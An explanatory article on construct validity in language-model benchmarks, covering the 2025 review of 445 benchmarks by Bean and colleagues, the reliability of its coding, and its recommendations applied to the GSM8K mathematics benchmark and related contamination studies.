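# "Measuring What Matters": the 2025 review of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks

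## What construct validity is, and how it came to AI benchmarks (1955 to 2025)

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the ability or property the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study traits such as intelligence and anxiety that nobody can observe directly. AI researchers have since applied it to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score and compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and 40 colleagues, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and found a weakness in almost every one.

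GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, illustrates the parts of a benchmark. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer a word problem with a short free response, and each problem is a task item. The metric is the rule that turns answers into a score. GSM8K uses exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the correct one. People then base claims on the scores, for example that a model with 90% reasons better about mathematics than a model with 80%.

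The claim is harder to check than the two percentages. The higher-scoring model may have seen the problems, or similar ones, during training (contamination). The lower-scoring one may have reasoned correctly but put its answer in the wrong format. In that case, formatting skill is a confounder, meaning that it affects the score but isn't the phenomenon being measured.

### The problem of 1955

The classic treatment of this step from score to claim is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that worked out, between 1950 and 1954, what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

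Some tests are easy to validate. An employer who gives applicants a block-manipulation test can compare the scores with later job performance, and doesn't need to know what else the test measures. Job performance is the criterion, an independent outcome used to check the test. Personality traits have no such outcome. If a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, one psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Like the test, the rating is based on a small sample of behaviour, and there is no obvious reason to trust it more. Any further standard used to check the ratings would need to be checked too.

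Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing a pattern of expectations instead of searching for one decisive criterion. They imagined a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because X might measure academic ambition instead. So the investigator asks what else should be true if X measures anxiety. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It shows almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition explanation.

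They called the full set of such expectations a nomological network. Its laws, which may be strict or statistical, connect observable quantities with each other, the trait with observable quantities, and the trait with other traits. At least some of the laws must involve observable quantities, or the claim about the trait cannot be tested. Researchers learn more about a trait by adding connections or making existing ones more exact.

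Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how to estimate bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound. They expected further studies to narrow the range between 36% and 84%.

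Much of their advice applies to language models almost unchanged. If coaching raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark when training on similar problems raises only the benchmark score. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics. And two researchers who mean different things by "aggressiveness" cannot validate a test of it together, because evidence that convinces one may count against the test for the other.

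When an expected correlation fails to appear, the method alone can't show why, since either test or the theory may be at fault. The method also takes a lot of work. AI researchers borrowed this standard from psychology, where psychologists themselves often failed to meet it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed the 1955 recommendations and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

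### Seven kinds of evidence

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that the many named types of validity are all evidence for construct validity, as Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Bean and colleagues also use construct validity as the overarching term. The examples below come from one imagined benchmark, a set of 200 logic puzzles meant to measure reasoning.

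| Type of validity | What it concerns | Example from the imagined reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the test looks reasonable to someone who inspects it | A logic teacher reads the puzzles and agrees that solving them takes reasoning |
| Content | Whether the items cover all important aspects of the phenomenon | Every puzzle is about seating orders, so reasoning about causes is missing and content validity is weak |
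| Ecological | How closely the task resembles the real settings that the claim is about | Each puzzle gives exactly the facts needed, while a real request for a staff rota leaves some out, so ecological validity is weak |
| Predictive | Whether scores forecast performance outside the test | Models with high scores in March make fewer mistakes in planning real rotas in June |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other measures of the same phenomenon | Models that do well on the puzzles also do well on an established test of deduction |
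| Discriminant | Whether scores agree less with measures of different phenomena | Puzzle scores follow the deduction test much more closely than they follow a vocabulary test |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with an outside outcome that counts as success | Experts grade the models' reasoning on real cases, and models with better puzzle scores get better grades |

The types overlap. Cronbach and Meehl treated predictive validity as the form of criterion validity in which the outcome is measured after the test. Face validity is the easiest to obtain and the weakest, because it rests on impressions.

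### Can a general benchmark be repaired?

AI researchers first used benchmarks for narrow, practical tasks. From the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation worked within what they called the Common Task Framework: public training data, a group of competitors and a referee who scored their entries. By the late 2010s, benchmarks had broader aims. GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, was a suite of nine English-language tasks. Within a few years, the leading models approached or exceeded human scores on all nine, but experts could still easily find simple cases that those models got wrong.

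In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) set four criteria for benchmarks: validity, reliable labels, enough statistical power to detect real differences, and no reward for socially biased models. For validity, they asked at a minimum that a dataset reflect the full range of language in its domain, plausibly test every relevant behaviour, and contain no accidental cues that a model could exploit to reach near-human scores. They also argued against the popular remedy of keeping only the items that an existing model gets wrong. This makes a benchmark harder, but it can remove tests of skills that the task requires and the existing model already has.

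Bowman and Dahl illustrated their criterion of statistical power with a calculation. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and a few thousand items are enough to detect it. A rise from 98% to 98.1% also removes 5% of the errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. For validity, they wrote, "We know of no simple test." They also believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria, though they did not survey benchmarks to show this.

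Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, thought that repairing benchmarks was the wrong goal. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, with rooms such as "The Carrot Room". They argue that any dataset is finite, specific and made by particular people, so no score on it can stand for vision or language understanding in general, even if the dataset is expanded.

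Their evidence came from two benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. The makers of GLUE informally surveyed colleagues for proposals, received 30, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file format. The resulting tasks did not systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database built for another purpose, and 45% of its images came from the United States. Companies nonetheless made sweeping claims based on such scores. In January 2021, Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, an important milestone toward general AI.

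The objection that datasets are finite would apply equally to every psychological test. The stronger objection is about how benchmark makers chose the items. Content validity requires defining a domain and then sampling from it, and nobody had done this for "language understanding". Raji and colleagues recommended benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and audits, error analysis and other methods for broader questions. But they examined only two famous benchmark families, and their paper doesn't show how common the same faults were elsewhere.

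### Scoring benchmarks and collecting complaints

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored the quality of AI benchmarks. The team interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two team members then scored each of 24 benchmarks, 16 for foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) and 8 for other AI systems, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. Design averaged 10.8 and implementation 6.2. The developers of 17 benchmarks had published no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and the developers of 14 had neither repeated their evaluations nor reported statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, scored lowest at 5.5, while GPQA, a set of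 difficult science questions, scored 11.0.

Two of the criteria come close to construct validity. One is whether the developers define the tested ability, and the other is whether they describe how it translates into the task. Reuel and colleagues considered it beyond their scope to judge whether that translation works, and left this to experts in each field. A benchmark could therefore score highly for clear definitions and tidy code and still measure the wrong thing. The sample was also small and favoured benchmarks in common use.

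By then, the EU's AI Act had given benchmarks a part in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. In February 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. It sorted the criticisms into nine groups, one of which is weak construct validity. In one case it describes, an image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. In another, a study of four fairness benchmarks for language models found that they left concepts such as "stereotype" unspecified.

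Nearly 55% of the publications dated from 2023 or later, so criticism was growing quickly. But the collection cannot show how widespread the faults are. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers and followed their citations, and by default they left out papers that introduce new benchmarks, where benchmark authors explain what they did.

### The position papers of 2025

In the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the step where researchers define what they are measuring. They distinguish four levels of measurement: the loose everyday meaning of a phenomenon, an explicit definition that ties it to observable signs, the instruments that detect those signs, and the resulting measurements. For example, to measure how much a model's output demeans social groups,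 researchers would first choose the groups and list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They would then write guidelines for the people who count the patterns. Separating the definition from the instruments lets people without technical training dispute the definition. Members of an affected group might point out that the list omits a pattern they know well.

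Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a concept's everyday meaning to an instrument for measuring it. They mention two mathematics benchmarks. The MATH paper refers to "problem-solving abilities", while the FrontierMath paper refers to possible contributions to mathematical research, yet scores on both are treated as measures of mathematical reasoning. The argument is plausible and the examples fit it, but a handful of examples cannot show how often this happens.

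Alaa and colleagues tested the MedQA benchmark against real patient cases. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, and developers cite high scores as evidence of medical knowledge. The team matched each question to ten physicians' notes from a large hospital in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the assessment and plan, then compared seven models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the patient cases. PMY MedLlama had the best MedQA score, 0.75, but scored 0.36 on the real cases. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA with 0.54 and did best on the real cases with 0.48.

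They also calculated how often a model handled a real case correctly when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. If the exam question were a perfect predictor, this figure would be 1. For GPT-4 it was 0.29, close to its overall accuracy of 0.28 on real cases. Alaa and colleagues concluded that a correct exam answer adds little information. That is fair for GPT-4, but for three of the other models the figure was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than overall accuracy on real cases. They also describe a "modest correlation" between models' exam and real-case accuracies, which overstates the relationship. Across their seven pairs of figures, the correlation is practically zero (about −0.06).

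The experiment covers only seven models and one hospital, so it is a demonstration, as the team presents it. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its score for reasons that may have little to do with medical knowledge. Matching a question with a patient because they share a correct answer is also a rough method. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can check predictive validity with data that hospitals already hold.

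In the same year, Salaudeen, Reuel (who had led *BetterBench*) and colleagues published *Measurement to Meaning*, which they describe as a validity-centered framework for AI evaluation. By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, had cited *Measurement to Meaning*.

By the middle of 2025, researchers had good arguments that benchmark scores often fail to support the claims made from them, along with frameworks for doing better and close studies of a few well-known cases. The largest systematic assessment among these works scored 24 benchmarks but did not judge their validity. Nobody in this line of work had read hundreds of papers that introduce benchmarks and tallied whether their authors define the phenomenon, how they pick task items, and whether they offer any evidence that the score measures what they say it does.

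## How the review chose and coded 445 benchmarks, and what it found (November 2025)

The review by Bean and colleagues has 42 authors, and 29 experts in machine learning and language processing coded the papers. The authors come from universities such as Oxford, Stanford and Yale, and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. One author, Deborah Raji, argued in 2021 that no dataset can stand for a general ability. The paper appeared online on 3 November 2025, and Bean and colleagues presented it in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

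### From 46,114 papers to 445

The team started with 46,114 papers from three machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". Only 14 of these were from 2018 or 2019.

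Many of the 2,189 papers presented a new technique and used existing benchmarks only to test it. To remove them, the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read each title and abstract and answer three questions in turn. This step rejected 1,251 papers that didn't seem to create a benchmark, 92 whose benchmarks needed audio, video or other material beyond text and images, and 324 whose main contribution was something else. Reviewers then went through the remaining 522 papers and kept 445.

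The team checked the model's screening by sorting 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had correctly kept 8 papers, wrongly kept 2, wrongly rejected 1 and correctly rejected 39. Precision, the share of kept papers that belonged in the review, was 8/(8 + 2) = 80%. Recall, the share of relevant papers that the model kept, was 8/(8 + 1) = 89%.

Low precision does little harm here, because human reviewers later removed the wrongly kept papers. Recall matters more, because nobody rechecked the papers the model had rejected. The 89% recall figure is based on only nine relevant papers, of which the model kept eight, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%. One of the 40 rejected papers in the sample was relevant. The same rate among all 1,667 rejected papers would mean about 42 missed benchmarks, but the sample is compatible with anything from 1 to about 220.

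Losing relevant papers distorts the results only if those papers differ from the 445 that remained, and they might. The one relevant paper lost in the check was excluded at the third question, about a paper's main contribution. Papers that introduce a benchmark alongside a new method are the most likely to be excluded there, and they may devote less space to defining and defending the benchmark.

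### How the reviewers coded a paper

Each paper had one main reviewer, chosen for expertise in the area, who read it and answered a fixed list of questions, the codebook, about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the authors' claims. A second reviewer then sorted the answers into a short list of options that could be counted, and the main reviewer checked the result. So for most papers, only the main reviewer judged the paper itself.

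The team published its annotations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. One entry is for SWT-Bench, which gives a model a report of a software bug and asks it to write a test that reproduces the bug. The reviewer recorded that the benchmark has an explicit, widely agreed definition of what it measures, a realistic task, items selected from real bug reports by set rules, and results summarised with a simple mean.

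A benchmark made of negotiation games was harder to code. The reviewer noted that its title refers to "agency", that the paper gives alignment as its main motivation, and that the games also involve negotiation skill and theory of mind (working out what others believe). The reviewer coded the phenomenon as contested and the scenario as invented, and recorded no discussion of validity. Unlike SWT-Bench, the paper did report how much its scores varied.

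### What the 445 papers contained

Reasoning was the most common phenomenon, at 18.5% of benchmarks, followed by alignment at 8.1% and code generation at 5.7%. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. They considered 52.2% of those definitions widely agreed and 47.8% contested, such as definitions of "harmlessness". A contested definition can still be a good one, since a paper can state exactly what it means by harmlessness even if other researchers would define it differently.

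Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language request into a working database query. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. In one of these, models read fictional conversations and answer questions about what the participants believe. Representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%, and partly real tasks, such as shopping on a mock website, appeared in 32.3%. Some benchmarks fell into several categories.

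A benchmark's items are a sample of all the items its authors could have used. In 55.2% of benchmarks, authors chose at least some items by mapping out the possible tasks and picking from them deliberately. In 46.2% they filtered a larger collection by set rules, and in 17.1% they drew items at random. Convenience sampling, or taking whatever data is readily available, gives the weakest grounds for generalising beyond the items, and 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of benchmarks, took items from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, and generated items with a language model in 31.2%.

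Exact match was by far the most common metric, used in 81.3% of benchmarks and as the only metric in 40.7%. In the codebook, this category also includes precision, recall and related measures. A language model graded the answers in 17.1% of benchmarks, and people rated them in 13.0%.

Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A score of 80% on a 500-item benchmark has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If a paper reports only the average scores of two models, readers cannot tell whether a one-point lead is more than chance.

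Authors offered evidence that their benchmark was valid in 53.4% of papers. The bar for this was low, since the codebook question was whether authors gave their own assessment of the benchmark's validity. For example, the evidence recorded for SWT-Bench is the limitation that all its problems are in Python. Fewer papers compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena (35.2%) or with human performance (32.4%).

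Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. In the codebook totals, however, reviewers marked 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves and found an actual comparison in only 23, about 5%. Checks like the one Alaa and colleagues ran on medical exam questions were rare.

In 435 of 453 answers, the reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition. Broader claims, such as that an exam score shows doctor-level expertise, may arise mostly after publication, when other people cite the scores.

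The team's summary chart combines five codebook items and marks the benchmarks that follow best practice on all of them. Four of the team, including Bean and Hafner, later wrote in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that the "vast majority" of benchmarks fell short on at least one of the five. The separate figures for each item are more informative, because such a demanding combined standard makes that result likely. If 70% of papers followed each practice, independently of the others, only 17% would follow all five.

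### How far two reviewers agreed

To find out how much the answers depended on the reader, the team had two reviewers independently code 46 randomly chosen papers. Averaged over 30 codebook items, they agreed 68.1% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, so the team also calculated a corrected score, the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of answer options, and 1/k is how often two reviewers would agree if they picked options at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing.

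Whether a paper explicitly defines its phenomenon is a yes-or-no question, so k is 2. The reviewers agreed on 53.66% of papers, which corresponds to 22 of 41. The corrected score is (0.5366 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.073, barely above chance. In the other 19 papers, one reviewer found a definition and the other did not. The share of the 41 papers with a definition could shift by as much as 46 percentage points, depending on whose answers count for those 19. The 78.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many papers define what they measure.

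A coin toss may be too low a baseline. If two reviewers each answered yes for a random 78% of papers, they would agree 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), more often than the real reviewers did. With 41 papers, the shortfall could be due to chance, but the check gives no evidence that the reviewers shared a standard for what counts as a definition.

The other main results vary widely in reliability:

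| Result | Codebook item | Agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.2% define the phenomenon | Phenomenon defined | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| 47.8% of definitions are contested | Definition contested | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks | Realism of the task | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| 12.3% rely only on convenience sampling | Sampling method | 37.8% | 0.122 |
| 42.6% take items from existing benchmarks | Source of items | 54.2% | 0.561 |
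| 81.3% use exact match | Metric | 55.4% | 0.512 |
| 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or tests | Statistical methods | Not reported | Not reported |
| 53.4% offer evidence of validity | Authors' own assessment | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| 32.4% include a human baseline | Human baseline | 80.5% | 0.610 |

For sampling method, item source and metric, reviewers could tick several options. For these, the agreement column gives the average overlap, which is the number of options both reviewers ticked divided by the number either ticked. Before correcting for chance, the team counted any overlap above 0.3 as agreement. For example, if one reviewer ticked "convenience" and "targeted" and the other ticked only "targeted", the overlap is 0.5 and they count as agreeing. Even under this lenient rule, the reviewers agreed on the sampling method for only about 56% of papers.

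The mean corrected score over all 30 items is 0.524. Bean and colleagues call this moderate consistency and conclude that their coding is reliable overall, though they acknowledge that realism and sampling scored lower. The mean is a poor guide to the main results because it includes easy items, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.939) and whether it has separate training and test data (0.951), while the items on definitions, realism and sampling score near the bottom.

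A high agreement score can also overstate how reliable the reviewers were. They scored 0.854 on whether a paper's claims fit its definition, but they answered yes for 96% of papers. Two people who each said yes to a random 96% of papers would agree about 92% of the time, and the reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time. The score's formula doesn't adjust for such lopsided answers. The team preferred it because the usual alternatives, such as Cohen's kappa, can give very low scores when nearly all the answers are the same.

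The 16.0% figure is the first key finding in the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). However, the review's table of agreement between reviewers has no row for statistical methods. Looking for error bars takes less judgement than rating realism, so reviewers probably agreed on it more often, but the published scores can't confirm this. In the annotations on Hugging Face, the statistics field is also blank for at least one benchmark, RAGTruth, which is about invented content in model answers. The blank could mean either that the RAGTruth paper reported no statistics or that the reviewer skipped the question.

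### Figures that don't match

Several numbers differ between sections of the paper. In the results, for example, 12.3% of benchmarks rely only on convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" use it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In the recommendations, the total is 27.0%.

The figures for reused data conflict more plainly. The results give 42.6% for items from existing benchmarks and, separately, 38.2% for human exams and other existing sources. The recommendations, however, give 38.2% as the share that reuse either benchmarks or exams. That combined share must be at least 42.6%, so 38.2% understates how common reuse is. Bean and colleagues repeat the 38% figure on the web page of an Oxford lab that some of them belong to.

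"Measuring What Matters" reports two figures for the share of benchmarks with machine-made items, 31.2% and 47.5%. Both could be correct, because the lower figure covers items written by language models, while the higher covers "synthetic examples", which may also include items that a program generates from templates.

The codebook totals are also slightly too high, with 455 answers for the 445 papers on whether the definition is contested and 454 on several other questions. The team doesn't explain the extra answers and seems to have used different totals for different percentages. The 78.2% of papers that give a definition is 348 out of 445, while the 35.2% that compare results with other benchmarks matches 160 out of 454. The choice of total changes a percentage by about two points at most.

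A more significant discrepancy is whether most definitions are agreed or contested. In the text, 52.2% of definitions are agreed, but the codebook totals show 225 "contested" answers and 203 "widely agreed". Both could be true, because the totals may include papers that use a contested term without defining it.

### From the paper to the headlines

"Measuring What Matters" reports that 21.8% of the benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. In a later article for a wider audience, however, Bean and colleagues wrote that "about half of papers" gave no clear definition of what they intended to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute also said that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them.

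Adding the benchmarks with contested definitions doesn't produce a half either. They make up 47.8% of the 78.2% that have a definition, or 37.4% of all benchmarks. Together with the 21.8% that have no definition, they come to about 59%. The "half" may be the 47.8%, with "contested" changed to "unclear". On the lab's web page, Bean and colleagues write more carefully that roughly half of benchmarks lack "clear, uncontested definitions". The reviewers rarely agreed on these questions, so all of these percentages are rough.

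Some news coverage made even stronger claims. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* described hundreds of the "most widely used" tests as "deeply flawed". The team selected papers by conference and keyword and didn't measure how widely the benchmarks were used, so the review can't support a claim about the most widely used ones. The team also counted missing error bars as a weakness, though that isn't necessarily a deep flaw.

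### Benchmarks outside the review

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that a review of leading conferences misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialised venues such as medical journals. GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark they use to illustrate their recommendations, was itself released by a company, OpenAI. Industry researchers are still well represented, with 33 of the reviewed papers having only industry authors and 186 having authors from both industry and academia. The absence of tests that companies keep private is a larger gap, as Computing also pointed out.

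The keyword search also excluded papers that never used the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, such as those that called their work a "dataset" or a "test suite" instead. Benchmarks for speech or video were outside the review's scope.

The newest papers in the review date from 2024, so the review cannot show whether researchers have built benchmarks more carefully since then.

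## The eight recommendations, applied to the GSM8K mathematics benchmark

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and a 28-item checklist for people designing a benchmark or judging an existing one. They applied the recommendations to GSM8K as a demonstration because the benchmark is widely used and meets many, though not all, of them in simple ways.

OpenAI released GSM8K with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021). It has 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets (six). A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, but the language models of 2021 struggled. Cobbe and colleagues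 estimated by extrapolation that a model trained on these problems in the ordinary way would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80% accuracy, about 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in their largest model.

### Define the phenomenon

Without a definition, two readers can take the same score as evidence of different abilities. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to define the phenomenon precisely, state which aspects they leave out, and measure any sub-skills separately. If a term has no agreed meaning, authors can also say what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning.

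GSM8K is fairly well defined. Its makers describe the task (grade-school problems with basic arithmetic) and the phenomenon (informal reasoning). They also say the difficulty lies partly in interpreting the question and partly in working through the steps. But a model gets a single score for both, so misreading a question lowers the score as much as skipping a step. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much each problem depends on each skill.

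### Measure only the phenomenon

This recommendation guards against confounders such as formatting skill. The checklist items are to control for unrelated skills, assess the effect of format requirements, and validate any software that extracts answers from a model's response. Authors can test a confounding skill separately or let a model retry when only the format was wrong.

The obvious confounder in GSM8K is calculation. Cobbe and colleagues found that arithmetic slips were a common source of errors and gave their models a calculator. The benchmark itself doesn't include one, so two teams can get different scores for the same model depending on whether they provide it. Bean and colleagues propose having the model answer with an expression, such as 4 × 2 × 12 / 16, and letting the scoring software calculate the result. This removes the arithmetic slips, but models can make mistakes with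 the new format.

A later study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), had problems extracting models' answers. Its testing software's default limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut off some models before they had finished their solutions, so the team raised the limit to 1,000. The software also took the last number in a response as the answer. For some models, the team had people extract badly formatted answers by hand, which didn't change the main findings.

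### Build a representative dataset

An unrepresentative sample of items supports only narrow claims. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, quality checks on all items, and variations known to cause errors in language models, such as rewordings of the same question.

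GSM8K's writers worked from a varied set of example problems, and Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that differ only superficially. After comparing different workers' answers, they estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems have serious faults. Bean and colleagues approve of this and would add reworded questions. The faults matter more as models improve. If a model scores 97%, faulty problems could account for up to two-thirds of its errors.

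### Acknowledge the limits of reused data

A benchmark built from an older dataset inherits that dataset's flaws, and models are more likely to have seen the material in training. Authors who reuse data should say so, analyse the older dataset's strengths and weaknesses, explain their changes, and compare scores on the old and new versions. This recommendation hardly applies to GSM8K, whose problems were new, but other researchers have since reused them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, built a benchmark from 100 GSM8K test problems, documented their changes and compared models' scores on both sets.

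### Prepare for contamination

Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process in which researchers keep adopting whatever raises scores on a popular benchmark, until their methods suit that benchmark in particular. In their checklist, they recommend testing for contamination, holding back some items, and checking whether the source material appears in common training data. OpenAI published every GSM8K test problem. Bean and colleagues would have held some back and added a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to find and remove test material in training data.

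Training on problems similar to the test items can raise scores a great deal. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to generate problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in computer code, and trained a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on them. The model's GSM8K score rose from 44.6% to 68.2%, and to 81.5% when a second model checked candidate solutions. The GSM8K score alone can't show whether such a model has improved at other kinds of mathematics.

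In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This step and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K.

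The new problems closely matched those in GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new ones were probably no harder.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored little or no lower. Even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have memorised.

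Bean and colleagues cite these drops as a likely sign of contamination. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious. They measured the probability that each model assigns to the text of the GSM8K test problems, which tends to be higher for text the model has seen in training. This probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop in score on new problems. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but their scores dropped very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model. Training on similar problems is contamination in the broad sense, but choosing versions by score inflates results in a different way.

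Mirzadeh and colleagues turned each of 100 GSM8K problems into a template with blanks for names and numbers, generated 50 variants from each, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the variants. The drop in score from the originals to the variants was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

The result for 21 out of 25 models is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. Every model took the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would do better on them without having seen them. The team kept the numbers in similar ranges to limit this. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much scores varied between the 50 sets of variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B, but chance alone can produce that much variation. If a model has an 80% chance of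 solving each problem, its best and worst results on 50 sets of 100 will typically differ by about 18 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65% on such problems, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, also did significantly worse. These failures show sensitivity to wording, which the third recommendation covers, more than contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues conjectured that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't truly reason. This is a broad conclusion to draw from 2024 models, some of which lost almost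 no accuracy when the names and numbers changed.

GSM8K no longer separates the leading models. The best had scored above 95% by June 2024, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) includes it among the benchmarks that neared their ceiling between 2020 and 2025. Developers have since stopped reporting scores even on some harder tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic give no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

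### Use statistics to compare models

One model's small lead over another can come from the choice of test questions. Bean and colleagues ask authors to justify the number of questions and report the uncertainty of every main score. Two further requests concern human raters and subjective labels, which GSM8K doesn't have.

Suppose model A solves 425 of 500 problems (85%) and model B solves 435 (87%). If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is

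√(0.85 × 0.15/500 + 0.87 × 0.13/500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

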